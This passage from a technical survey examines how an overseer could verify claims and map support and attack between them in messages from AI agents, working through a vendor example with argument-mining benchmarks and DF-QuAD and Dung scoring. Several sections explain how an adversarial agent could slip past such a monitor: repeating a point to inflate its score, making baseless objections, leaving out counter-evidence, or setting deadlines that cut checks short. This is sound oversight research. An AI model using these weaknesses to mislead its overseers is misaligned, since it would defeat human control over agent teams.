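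Splitting can also lose the fact that two claims are about the same vendor. "One approved vendor is both the cheapest and free of outages" becomes a claim that one approved vendor is the cheapest and a claim that one approved vendor is free of outages, and these may be different companies.

No general test for such losses seems to exist. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works on fact-checking and formal methods, techniques whose results a second program can check. They found no accepted criterion for whether splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth conditions. They collected work up to the end of August 2026 by following citations, and they note that not finding a criterion this way doesn't prove that none exists. As a first step, they propose stating the property in natural logic, a way of reasoning directly over sentences, and testing existing extractors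 against it.

Coverage scores are only a rough substitute. An extractor could cover every detail about the movie and still lose the fact that the details all describe the same movie. Kekatos and colleagues add that even a split that preserves truth may lose what a reader would infer from the original message, such as that Vendor A's new chief executive caused the outages.

### Whether splitting improves verdicts

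Studies conflict on whether splitting a claim into simpler ones makes it easier to judge. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost, and advised against it until it brought a clear benefit. For numerical claims, *QuanTemp* (2024) reported a 31.6% gain in F1 from splitting, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it lowered performance because some of the sub-questions drew the model away from the central fact. That system also sampled several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered different aspects of it, so splitting had little to add.

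Hu and colleagues found that the effect of splitting depends on how good the checker is. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger checker, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

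Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity k. Without splitting, the system's accuracy is A(k₀)(1 − e), where k₀ is the complexity of the original text and e is the error from one search for evidence. With splitting, it is A(k₁)(1 − E), where k₁ is lower but E includes the extractor's mistakes and the errors of many searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker improves from 70% to 85% on the simpler claims, splitting raises the system's accuracy from about 67% to 72%. If a strong checker improves only from 90% to 93%, splitting lowers the system's accuracy from about 86% to 79%. These figures are only illustrative because Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately.

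The effect of splitting depended on how many statements a text contained. For texts made of nine statements, F1 was 0.62 without splitting, 0.73 with six claims and 0.62 again with nine. For single statements, F1 was highest without splitting, at 0.94, and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. Having a model review its list of claims for errors also helped. On a set of ChatGPT answers, FActScore's splits lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, and adding the review raised it to 67.0%.

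Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, trace much of the conflict to how evidence is matched to claims. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators picked out the passages relevant to each. With those passages and the correct verdict on every smaller claim, Qwen3-14B's F1 on the whole rumours rose from 0.56 to 0.63. A working system wouldn't have the correct verdicts, and with the model's own verdicts F1 was 0.60. When the researchers supplied all the evidence with every smaller claim instead of only the relevant passages, F1 fell to 0.43, well below the result without splitting.

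Overseers of agents may find it easier to match evidence to claims than people checking rumours do, because the outage log bears on c1 and the approval register on c3. But current checkers are much stronger than those in most of these tests, so splitting is likely to improve accuracy less. The better reason to split is probably that the overseer can send back the one claim that failed, with the record that contradicts it.

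## How accurately can machines find support and attack between claims?

The list of claims from the vendor message doesn't show that c1, c2 and c3 are there to justify c4. Argument mining is meant to recover such links. Researchers have mostly worked on student essays, medical abstracts and political debates, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well argument mining would work on agents' messages.

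### The four tasks

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) divides argument mining into four tasks. Software first finds the spans, the stretches of text that make up the argument. It then labels each span, usually as a claim (a point the writer argues for) or a premise (a reason for it). In this narrower sense, c4 in the vendor message is a claim, and c1, c2 and c3 are premises. Next, the software decides which pairs of spans are linked, and in which direction. In the vendor message, three of the six possible pairs are linked. Finally, the software labels each link as support or attack.

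Errors accumulate because a link can be right only if both of its ends are. Suppose an extractor finds 88% of the claims in a message, which is roughly Claimify's coverage of checkable details. If it misses claims at random, it finds both ends of 77% of the links. If the next step finds 70% of those links and the last step labels 90% of them correctly, the finished graph contains just under half of the true links, even though no single step is especially bad.

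Some systems avoid the chain by having one model write out the whole graph at once. When Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, the single pass was generally better at finding links. Finding links still depends on finding claims, though, because the model can't link to a claim it overlooked.

### Scores on ready-made pairs

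Models score best when researchers supply the pairs and the model only has to label them. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two such collections. The first, UKP, has sentences about eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and the model decides whether each sentence argues for the topic, against it, or not at all. The second, Args.me, comes from debate websites and uses only the labels "for" and "against". GPT-5.2 labelled 78.0% of the UKP sentences and 91.9% of the Args.me arguments correctly, where guessing would give 33% and 50%. Asking the same question in four wordings and taking a vote raised these figures to 80.4% and 92.4%.

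The models' most frequent mistake was to label a neutral sentence as an argument. Learned associations with the topic seem to contribute to this. On the death penalty, 43% of the three best models' errors were neutral sentences labeled as opposition. Sentences with "but" or "although" also caused many errors, because the models labeled them by the concession in the first half instead of the main point in the second.

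The opposite mistake matters more for the vendor message. In about 2,000 cases, models treated a statistic or research finding as plain information when the writer was using it to support an argument. Claims c1, c2 and c3 are this kind of statement. A system that classifies "Vendor A had two outages last quarter" as background information will draw no arrow from it to c4. GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake, while gpt-oss-120b accounted for more than half of the cases.

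Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the human labels. Pietroń's team had an annotator reconsider 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's label differed from the original, and the annotator judged GPT-5.2's label correct for 87 of them. Counting those as correct would raise the model's accuracy on this topic from about 78% to about 82%. But the annotator didn't recheck the sentences for which the two labels matched, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

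In both collections, one item in every pair is the debate's topic or thesis. An argument graph also needs links between individual statements, which are harder to judge. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) presents 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates, which experts in EU politics labelled as support, attack or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an accuracy of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.78 without examples or special training. The human annotators agreed with each other on 76.6% of the pairs, so there may not be much room for a higher score on this set.

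A small model did far worse on the same parliamentary pairs. In *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from eight existing datasets, and it scored 87.2% on held-out pairs from those datasets. On the parliamentary pairs, Cunningham and colleagues measured its accuracy at 0.21, which is worse than picking one of the three labels at random. The model had apparently learned patterns specific to the eight datasets and little about argument in general. An overseer's developers should therefore discount any score from a model trained and tested on the same kind of text, unless that text is agents' messages.

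### Debating the doubtful pairs

*From Argument Components to Graphs* tests whether several models can label pairs of statements better than one. A "manager" model estimates how likely support, attack and no link are for each pair. If its confidence in the top label is above 70%, the software accepts that label. Otherwise, two debaters argue for the two most likely labels and a judge decides. The tests used 2,407 pairs from student essays. People had marked where each statement began and ended, and both statements in a pair always came from the same paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the manager and both debaters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

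This procedure had an F1 of 0.585, averaged over the three labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had 0.578, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. For attack links, the procedure's F1 was 0.427, compared with 0.412 for the single model. Only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks, so a few different answers would change that comparison.

When the agents debated every pair, they corrected 249 labels but spoiled 236, and the average F1 fell to 0.561. The manager was usually right when it was confident, so one debater had to build a plausible case for a wrong label, which sometimes misled the judge. An argument miner that uses debate can therefore be persuaded to accept a false link. Limiting debate to doubtful pairs, 14% of the total, avoided most of this harm and most of the computation.

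### Scores on whole graphs

Scores drop sharply when the software has to build the graph from raw text. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists the statements in a text and picks out the main conclusion. It then prompts a language model to identify which statements support or attack that conclusion, and repeats this for each of those statements until it finds no more links. The paper reports runs with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

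The table gives its F1 scores (out of 100) on a collection of student essays and on AbstRCT, a collection of medical trial abstracts. A link counts as correct in the third column if it connects the right two statements, and in the fourth only if its label is also right.

| Text | Spans | Links | Links with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts, human-marked spans | given | 51.5 | 46.2 |
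| Medical abstracts, raw text | 59.7 | 20.8 | 19.3 |
| Student essays, human-marked spans | given | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Student essays, raw text | 33.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The scores of 51.5 and 46.2 therefore apply only when people have already marked the spans. Pirozelli and colleagues present them as an improvement on an earlier trained system, which scored 39.7 and 38.7 on the same abstracts. But the earlier system appears to have found its own spans, so the fair comparison is with 20.8 and 19.3, which are lower than the earlier system's scores.

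The near-zero scores on essays make the system look worse than it would be in use, because a span counted as found only if it matched the human's span exactly. One extra word at either end made the span and all its links count as missed, though an overseer wouldn't care about that word. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, where an annotator ignored minor differences in wording, the system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. It also got 80.6% of the links right, excluding arguments where it found fewer than two of the right statements.

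The system can also write premises that the author left unstated, and two annotators rated these 2.86 out of 3 on average. For the vendor message, a good one might be "enough time has passed since approval to judge Vendor B". That would put the warrant on the graph, where an overseer could question it.

Lenient matching alone doesn't solve the problem. Bhargava and colleagues counted a span as found if it overlapped the human's span by at least half. They tested open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, and some smaller trained ones, on three kinds of conversation. The table shows one of the best set-ups, Qwen2.5-14B with five worked examples in its instructions.

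| Conversations | Share of true links found | Share of reported links that were right |
|---|---|---|
| BBC *Question Time* debates | 22% | 44% |
| Reddit comments on US presidential debates | 17% | 41% |
| Players solving a mystery together | 8% | 27% |

On *Question Time*, the model found 64% of the spans. If it missed spans independently, it found both ends of about 41% of the links and recovered only around half of those. Deciding which statements to link is the hard part. Once a model had linked the right two, it nearly always recognised support and usually recognised attack. The models mostly linked neighbouring statements, but in the Reddit and mystery conversations about a quarter of the true links joined statements at least three sentences apart.

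Results also depend heavily on the instructions. Without worked examples, the same Qwen model found only 2% of the *Question Time* links. But when Cunningham and colleagues added examples to the instructions for Qwen3 30B, its accuracy on the parliamentary pairs fell from 0.64 to 0.45. Larger and newer models would probably build better graphs, but they would still have to check a large number of possible pairs of claims.

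### Why most pairs are the problem

Consider a hypothetical message with 12 claims. These form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, of which suppose 10 are linked by support or attack. A classifier with 70% recall would find 7 of those 10 links. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would also wrongly report links in about 3 of the other 56 pairs.

| | True link | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a link | 7 | 3 | 10 |
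| Classifier reports no link | 3 | 53 | 56 |
| Total | 10 | 56 | 66 |

The classifier is right about 60 of the 66 pairs, an accuracy of 91%, but a program that never reported a link would score 85%. The F1 for links is 0.70. Three of the ten arrows on the overseer's graph are false, and three real links are missing. A missed attack can make a bad claim look sound when the overseer computes a verdict.

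Ready-made test sets hide this problem because they contain too few unlinked pairs. Savingy and Yun's test set has equal numbers of supports, attacks and unlinked pairs. If the 66 pairs had that mix, the same classifier would correctly find 31 links and report only one that doesn't exist.

In longer texts, a larger share of the links a classifier reports are false, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of claims, while the number of links probably grows more slowly. With 40 claims there are 780 pairs. If 33 of them are linked, about the same number per claim as before, the classifier finds 23 of those links and reports 37 false ones, so most of the links it reports are false. The largest parliamentary debate has 198 arguments, which makes 19,503 pairs, and a 5% false-positive rate would produce close to a thousand false links.

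The usual remedy is to consider fewer pairs. Comparing claims only within a paragraph, as in the essay tests, takes little computation but misses distant links, which an overseer needs when it reads a team's whole history. Working backwards from the conclusion, as Pirozelli and colleagues do, seems better suited to agents, because an overseer mainly needs to find what supports the action a message recommends. The recommendation is usually easy to identify, and with 12 claims, comparing the others to it takes 11 questions in the first round, while checking every pair would take 66.

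### Speakers who attack themselves

One kind of error is easy to spot without human labels. Alfano and colleagues wrote ten short debates of about ten arguments each and had Qwen2.5 7B label the links between arguments in two ways. First, they prompted the model for a label. Second, they read the model's probabilities for "attack", "support" and "unrelated", and accepted an attack or support link only if that label's probability was higher than the other two combined.

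With prompting, 17.75% of the attack links ran from a speaker's statement to an earlier statement by the same speaker, compared with 7.17% with probabilities. In one debate, Arthur argues against a carbon tax. He says that nobody can ignore the economic reality facing people in Birmingham, and then that the tax raises costs for households and firms. The second statement clearly supports the first, but the prompted model labelled it as an attack. Alfano and colleagues attribute such errors to surface wording, and both of Arthur's statements sound negative. Using probabilities also reduced the share of support links that ran between opposing speakers, from 14.93% to 1.08%.

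These rates are only weak evidence of accuracy, because people sometimes contradict themselves or concede a point to an opponent. Both methods also linked roughly four fifths of all possible pairs. In the *Question Time* debates, where the average conversation has nine spans and six links, human annotators linked about one pair in six. The ten debates were more focused than a television programme, but both methods probably still drew far too many links.

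An overseer of agents normally knows who sent each message, so it could pick out every link in which a sender attacks its own claim. It would be better to send these links for a second check than to discard them. Discarding them would remove many false links, but it would also hide real self-contradictions, which are among the more useful things an overseer could find.

### Labelling fallacies and persuasion techniques

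Software can also label individual sentences with known fallacies or persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or false dilemmas, without identifying links between claims. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) compared language models from several companies on detecting these techniques. The F1 score, averaged over the techniques, was 65.6 out of 100. The score appears to weigh the presence and absence of a technique equally. If so, random guessing would score about 50 at best.

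Scores varied widely around the average. A Claude Sonnet model scored 0.89 on loaded language, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. Most models struggled with clichés, bandwagon appeals ("everyone agrees") and black-and-white fallacies, which present two options as the only ones. Word choice often reveals loaded language, but recognising a black-and-white fallacy requires knowledge that a third option exists.

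Other results are similar. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports "moderate" performance for language models that labelled single sentences with six broad strategies. Savingy and Yun's trained Llama model scored 82.9% on texts with one fallacy, but only 50.8% on texts with several. Even the higher figure may not carry over to new text, given the related model's results on parliamentary debates.

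Such labels would help little with the vendor message, which has no loaded language or false dilemma. A careful reader might call the step from c3 to c4 a hasty generalisation, but only after learning that the company approved Vendor B nine days ago. The labels would also flag honest agents, as urgency and tone do, so they are a better reason for checking a sentence more closely than for withholding it.

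### How far these texts are from agents' messages

Of the texts in these tests, medical abstracts are probably the most like an agent's report on a finished task, because they are short and lead from findings to a conclusion. Student essays argue openly for one thesis, and most of their links stay within a paragraph. Parliamentary speeches have many authors who answer each other, as agents do, but they are more about political values than technical evidence such as outage logs. The mystery game is the closest match in purpose, because people pool clues to reach a shared answer. It had the lowest scores of the three kinds of conversation.

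Agents' messages should be easier in some respects than the mystery game's, because agents usually write complete sentences and the players often didn't. A good extractor also replaces "it" and "that" with what they refer to before the search for links. This should help, since Pietroń and colleagues examined 433 cases in which a model confused "for" with "against" and traced them mainly to such words. But the extractor may also remove "therefore" and "because", so the model that looks for links should see the original message alongside the list of claims.

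Agents' messages are harder in other respects. A message may depend on something another agent wrote fifty messages earlier, and models are weakest at distant links. It may also mix prose with code, figures and requests, which none of these collections contain. Finally, none of the essays, abstracts or speeches were written to get a false conclusion past an argument miner.

No published test seems to have measured how accurately software finds support and attack links in messages between AI agents. The test in *The Argument is the Explanation* comes close, since it used a risk assessment written by agents. But the software was finding facts that researchers had chosen to contradict the assessment, which is weak evidence of how many ordinary links it would miss or invent. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), which studies rhetoric written by language models, includes a detector for six propaganda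 techniques, but the detector was trained on news articles and labels sentences without linking them.

A proper test would not be hard to set up. Annotators could mark every link in a few hundred real messages from agent teams, including some written by an adversary. Researchers could then score the software on all pairs rather than on a balanced selection. They should also report how often the annotators agreed, since even people who knew the subject well disagreed on nearly a quarter of the parliamentary pairs.

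## What can an overseer compute from an argument graph?

To make a decision from an argument graph, an overseer needs a rule that turns the arrows into a verdict or a score for each claim. Such rules are exact, take little computation, and always give the same answer for the same graph. But that answer can depend on a single arrow, and argument miners still miss or wrongly add many arrows.

### Accepting what survives

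The best-known rule comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It uses only which arguments attack which, not their content. The overseer first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then adds each argument that the accepted ones defend by attacking all of its attackers. The overseer repeats the second step until nothing changes. The final set is called the grounded extension.

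Suppose three arguments about the vendors form a chain:

- a: The company should move to Vendor B.
- b: The company approved Vendor B only nine days ago, so its clean record means little.
- c: A sister company has used Vendor B for two years without an outage.

```
c ──attacks──▶ b ──attacks──▶ a
```

Nothing attacks c, so the rule accepts it. Only b attacks a, and c attacks b, so c defends a and the rule accepts a too. The grounded extension is {a, c}, and the recommendation stands. Now suppose the software misses the arrow from c to b. Nothing attacks b any more, so the rule accepts b and c and leaves out a. The recommendation no longer stands, even though the arguments are the same.

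If two arguments attack each other and no third one breaks the tie, the rule accepts neither. In Dung's example, one argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he wasn't because he was a Republican. An overseer could ask a person when there is such a tie.

Dung's graphs have no support arrows. In the purchasing agent's message as sent, no claim attacks another, so the rule accepts all four. It would accept c4, the recommendation to move to Vendor B, even if the agent had given no reasons for it.

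### Conclusions, premises and warrants

Vesic and Doder (2024), in *Argumentation theory*, a set of course slides, distinguish three types of attack. In the vendor example, they would look like this:

- Rebutting attacks a conclusion. "The company should stay with Vendor A, because moving would cost more than the outages did" rebuts c4.
- Undermining attacks a premise. "Vendor B had an outage on Tuesday" undermines c3, the claim that Vendor B has had none since approval.
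- Undercutting attacks the step from a premise to a conclusion. The nine-day-old approval, c5, undercuts the step from c3 to c4.

Dung's graphs can include all three kinds of attack if each point is a whole argument, with its premises, inference and conclusion. But the arrows don't show which part of an argument is attacked, and Modgil and Prakken note that Dung's theory gives no guidance on how to define the arguments and attacks. Their own framework, ASPIC+, builds arguments out of premises and rules, so each attack has a specific target.

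If each node is a single claim and arrows can only end at nodes, the graph can show rebutting and undermining but not undercutting. The software would have to draw an arrow from c5 to c4 or, more accurately, add the warrant as another claim and draw the arrow to that.

### From verdicts to scores

Graded methods also use support, and they give each claim a score from 0 to 1. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set out one widely used rule, DF-QuAD. Each claim has a starting score v. If its supporters have strengths s₁ to sₙ, their combined strength is

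S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

The attackers' combined strength, A, has the same form. With no supporters S is 0, and with no attackers A is 0. The difference then moves the claim towards 1 or 0:

- If S is at least A, the final score is v + (1 − v)(S − A).
- If A is larger, the final score is v − v(A − S).

Suppose c4 starts at 0.5 and its three supporters each have a strength of 0.9. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, so c4 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.9995. If c5 then attacks c4 with strength 0.9, the difference between support and attack is 0.999 − 0.9 = 0.099, and c4 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.099 = 0.5495.

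A single arrow therefore lowers the recommendation's score from near certainty to slightly above undecided. If the overseer releases only recommendations that score above 0.8, that arrow blocks it. If the threshold is 0.5, the recommendation passes even with c5 in the graph.

The score of c4 also depends on where c5's arrow points. If the software treats the step from c3 to c4 as a separate argument with strength 0.9 and points c5 at it, that argument's strength drops to 0.09. But c4 still scores 0.995, because the rule counts c1 and c2 as independent reasons to move. They aren't independent, since Vendor A's outages favour Vendor B only if Vendor B is more reliable. If the software instead groups all three premises into one argument of strength 0.9, c5 reduces that argument's strength to 0.09, and c4 scores 0.545. An overseer therefore needs the right grouping of premises as well as the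 missing fact.

DF-QuAD replaced an earlier rule, QuAD, whose scores could jump. Rago, Toni and colleagues explain in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* that under QuAD, a claim with strong attackers and no supporters could score 0, and adding one very weak supporter could then raise its score sharply. An overseer would not want a trivial extra sentence to change a score that much.

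Other rules give quite different scores. The quadratic energy rule, which Alfano and colleagues use, subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get α. If α is positive, the rule moves the claim's score a fraction α²/(1 + α²) of the way towards 1. With the same strengths as before, c4 scores 0.94 without c5 and 0.88 with it, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 either way. No formula is simply correct, and an overseer's designers would have to decide how many weak attacks it should take to offset one strong one. Doder, Amgoud and Vesic study this question in *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*.

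Agents that contradict each other also create loops, which QuAD can't handle. Rago, Čyras and Toni extended DF-QuAD to graphs with loops. They argue that a solution always exists, but they only conjecture that it is unique. In their version, two claims that start at 0.5 and attack each other both end at one third.

### Checking claims with generated arguments

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used DF-QuAD to judge whether claims were true. Three small open models each wrote up to three arguments for or against a claim. In some runs, they also wrote arguments about those arguments. The system merged the arguments into one tree, and GPT-4o mini rated each argument on a seven-step scale from "uncertain" (0.05) to "certain" (0.95). The system classified a claim as true if its final score was at least 0.5.

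The claim itself also needs a starting score. Ng and colleagues either fixed it at 0.5 or had GPT-4o mini rate the claim's truth. The table shows accuracy with one layer of arguments, on 500 claims of each type, half of them true.

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| *MArgE*, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
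| *MArgE*, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

Across all versions of the system, letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim before the arguments were counted raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, so much of the system's accuracy came from that initial rating. Compared with GPT-4o mini alone, the arguments improved accuracy on misconceptions, made almost no difference on multi-step questions and reduced accuracy on medicine, where the small models probably knew too little. An overseer that knows more than the agents it reads could similarly lose accuracy by giving their arguments too much weight.

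Ng and colleagues also compared *MArgE* with a debate in which one model defended the truth, another argued against it, and GPT-4o mini picked the winner. On misconceptions, the judge was right 82% to 84% of the time when Llama defended the truth against Phi, but only 59% to 68% when they swapped sides. With the same two models, *MArgE* was right about 82% of the time. But *MArgE* never told a model to argue for a falsehood, so this result doesn't show that the graph resists persuasion. Ng and colleagues suggest that low ratings would limit the influence of an adversary's arguments, but they leave testing this to future work.

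### Settling disputes between agents

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) applies Dung's rule to what agents remember. Sadowski and Chudziak gave three instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different priorities: client relationships, risk and finance. Each instance stored its own interpretation of the same events, including a 15% discount for a client. When asked a question, each proposed an answer and could attack the others'. The software then computed the grounded extension.

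The number of attacks depended on the question:

| Question | Attacks | Proposals that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | All three |
| Should the client's subsidiary get similar terms? | 2 | Risk and finance |
| What is the current risk exposure? | 3 | Risk |
| How should the team prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | None |

For the last question, each agent attacked both of the others, and the system reported the disagreement instead of choosing an answer. An overseer could do the same and show a person the competing recommendations with the objections to each.

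Sadowski and Chudziak don't claim that the system works better than simpler ones, and four questions wouldn't be enough to show it. On the risk question, the risk agent's proposal won because it attacked the other two and neither attacked back. The rule doesn't depend on whether those objections were good. If agents draw their own attack arrows, an adversary could get a colleague's sound proposal rejected with a baseless objection that nobody answers. The overseer should check an objection before adding its arrow to the graph.

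### Whether models rank arguments as the formulas do

An overseer could skip the formula and ask a language model which arguments are strongest. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such rankings match QuAD's. The test used 19 short online debates and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which people had already marked the links between arguments. QuAD used those links and gave every argument a starting score of 0.5. The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, received only a numbered list of arguments.

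With plain instructions, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.11 on both collections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. The models did worse on the play's two longer acts, which have 39 and 33 arguments, than on the third, which has 11. Llama 3 70B also agreed less with QuAD when the researchers changed the order of the arguments but kept the links the same. Its correlation for the play fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

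Low agreement with QuAD doesn't show that the models judged badly, because a model could rank an argument lower for being absurd, while QuAD had only the links and equal starting scores. But the test suggests that a model's ranking is a poor substitute for QuAD's calculation. With the best instructions, the models recovered the links in the online debates with an F1 of 0.71, yet their rankings correlated only moderately with QuAD's. It would probably be better to have a model list the links and a program calculate the scores. These models are from 2024, and current ones may well agree more closely with QuAD.

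### Where the starting scores come from

A formula can't correct a claim's bad starting score unless other claims in the graph counteract it. Alfano and colleagues had a model rate each argument for their fuzzy framework, which gives arguments and links degrees of strength. The model gave all seven arguments in a carbon tax debate 0.8 or 0.9, which barely separated them. The researchers then adjusted each rating according to how predictable the argument's wording was given the text before it, which spread the scores from 0.40 to 1.

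A fluent false claim can be predictable, and a true one that changes the conclusion, such as the approval date, may lose strength because it is surprising. Alfano and colleagues checked whether the scores in their ten debates looked more meaningful, but not whether true arguments scored higher than false ones.

A sensible starting score may have almost no effect when a message is one-sided and the sender has left out an objection. Suppose the overseer's model rates the move to Vendor B as a terrible idea and gives c4 a starting score of 0.05. Three supporters of strength 0.9 and no attackers still raise the score to 0.999. Adding the omitted objection, c5, as an attacker of c4 brings the final score down to 0.14.

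An overseer could base the starting scores of factual claims on verification results instead of a model's impressions. If c1, c2 and c3 match the records and get a strength of 1, c4 scores 1 as long as nothing attacks it. A confirmed c5, also at strength 1, would cancel their combined support and return c4 to its starting score. That seems reasonable for c5, but even a trivial fact with an arrow to c4 would have the same effect if confirmed. Link strengths could limit this by separating how much a fact matters from how true it is. Alfano and colleagues multiply the strength of each link by the strength of the claim at the start of the arrow.

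### Restated support

DF-QuAD counts every supporter as a new reason, even if it repeats an old one. Suppose a recommendation starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.6 and one attacker of strength 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.35. If the sender words the supporting point in three different ways and the software lists them as three claims, their combined strength is 0.936 and the recommendation scores 0.518. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.5, the recommendation is now accepted only because the sender repeated a point.

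The vendor message has a milder version of this problem. Claim c2 repeats most of c1, so the score of 0.9995 counts Vendor A's two outages twice.

Amgoud and David, in *An Adjustment Function for Dealing*, propose reducing the strengths of similar attackers before combining them, because similar attackers partly repeat each other. Amgoud, in *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral*, argues that supporters need a comparable adjustment. In *MArgE*, merging arguments with similar meanings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. But none of the models in *MArgE* was trying to gain influence by repetition, so merging could still be worthwhile against an adversary. Merging would not catch two differently worded claims that rest on the same faulty log.

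Dung's rule doesn't count support, so repeating a claim can't add any. Repeating it in different words can still help it escape an attack. If the software links an objection to one wording but not to another, the rule rejects the first and accepts the second.

### Silence

Dung summarises the idea behind the theory with a saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrates it with a quarrel. Two people, A and B, come from countries at war and argue about who is blocking negotiations. A says that B's government doesn't recognise A's. B replies that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. A then calls B's government a terrorist government, and the exchange stops. Nothing attacks this last statement, so A wins whether or not it is true.

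This rule is reasonable in a debate where both sides have had time to answer. In a team of agents, an argument may have no attacker because nobody disagreed, nobody looked, the one agent that knew better said nothing, or the miner missed the link. The purchasing agent's unexplained Friday deadline makes this worse, since it may end the exchange before anyone checks when the company approved Vendor B. DF-QuAD has the same weakness, because A is 0 whether a checker searched for objections and found none or nobody searched.

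The overseer could at least record next to each score whether anyone looked for objections, and where. It could also have a model write objections, as in *MArgE*. A model that hasn't been given the approval register can't supply c5, but it could generate a question about how long ago the company approved Vendor B.

A stricter approach is to reverse the burden of proof. For each important warrant, the overseer adds a claim that attacks the recommendation, such as "nobody has shown that Vendor B's record is long enough to judge". Only evidence can attack that claim. Under Dung's rule, c4 then fails until someone produces a long enough record, and nine days would not be enough. Most recommendations rest on several warrants, so doing this for every message would delay a lot of honest work. It seems better suited to actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as signing a contract.

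## How reliably can each claim be checked?

Scores based on verified facts are only as reliable as the verification. A checker has to retrieve relevant evidence, decide what it establishes about the claim, and combine the results into a verdict. For example, claim c1 is that Vendor A had two outages last quarter. A complete outage log with two entries for the quarter entails c1, and a complete log with six entries contradicts it. A log that stops mid-quarter after one entry leaves c1 undecided, because a second outage may have happened later.

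When several pieces of evidence bear on one claim, the checker needs a rule for combining them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that gives each part of a claim to several models. The system counts evidence with a shared origin only once and accepts a contradiction only if two models find it.

### When the checker has the document

The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it, so the checker doesn't have to search for evidence. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Hobbs and Hinson's system and the best single model on the public leaderboard both scored 79.5% in November 2026. Progress has been slow, since *HalluGuard* (2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open model, a year earlier.

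Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help much. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a frontier model called Astra averages 73.8% at low reasoning effort and 74.1% at high effort on 495 of these claims. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, averages 73.3%. These averages are rough because some of the eleven datasets contributed fewer than ten unsupported claims.

The test data may partly explain the ceiling on scores. The leading systems all score between 59% and 61% on one dataset, ExpertQA, but about 90% on another, REVEAL. Since such different systems do equally badly on ExpertQA, ambiguous claims or doubtful labels in that dataset are a likely cause.

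For an overseer, the type of error matters more than the average error rate. Two of the models inside Hobbs and Hinson's system each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If an overseer used such a model to check 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, the model would flag about 34 of the false claims and 105 of the true ones, so about three out of four warnings would be mistaken. Longer messages are also more likely to trigger a false warning. If errors were independent, an honest message with ten claims would have only a 31% chance of passing without one.

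Agreement between models is more informative. Those two models both judged a claim supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those cases. An overseer could release such claims and focus on the rest. But their accuracy would probably be lower on an adversary's messages, because most claims in the largest dataset are supported by their documents.

### When the checker has to search

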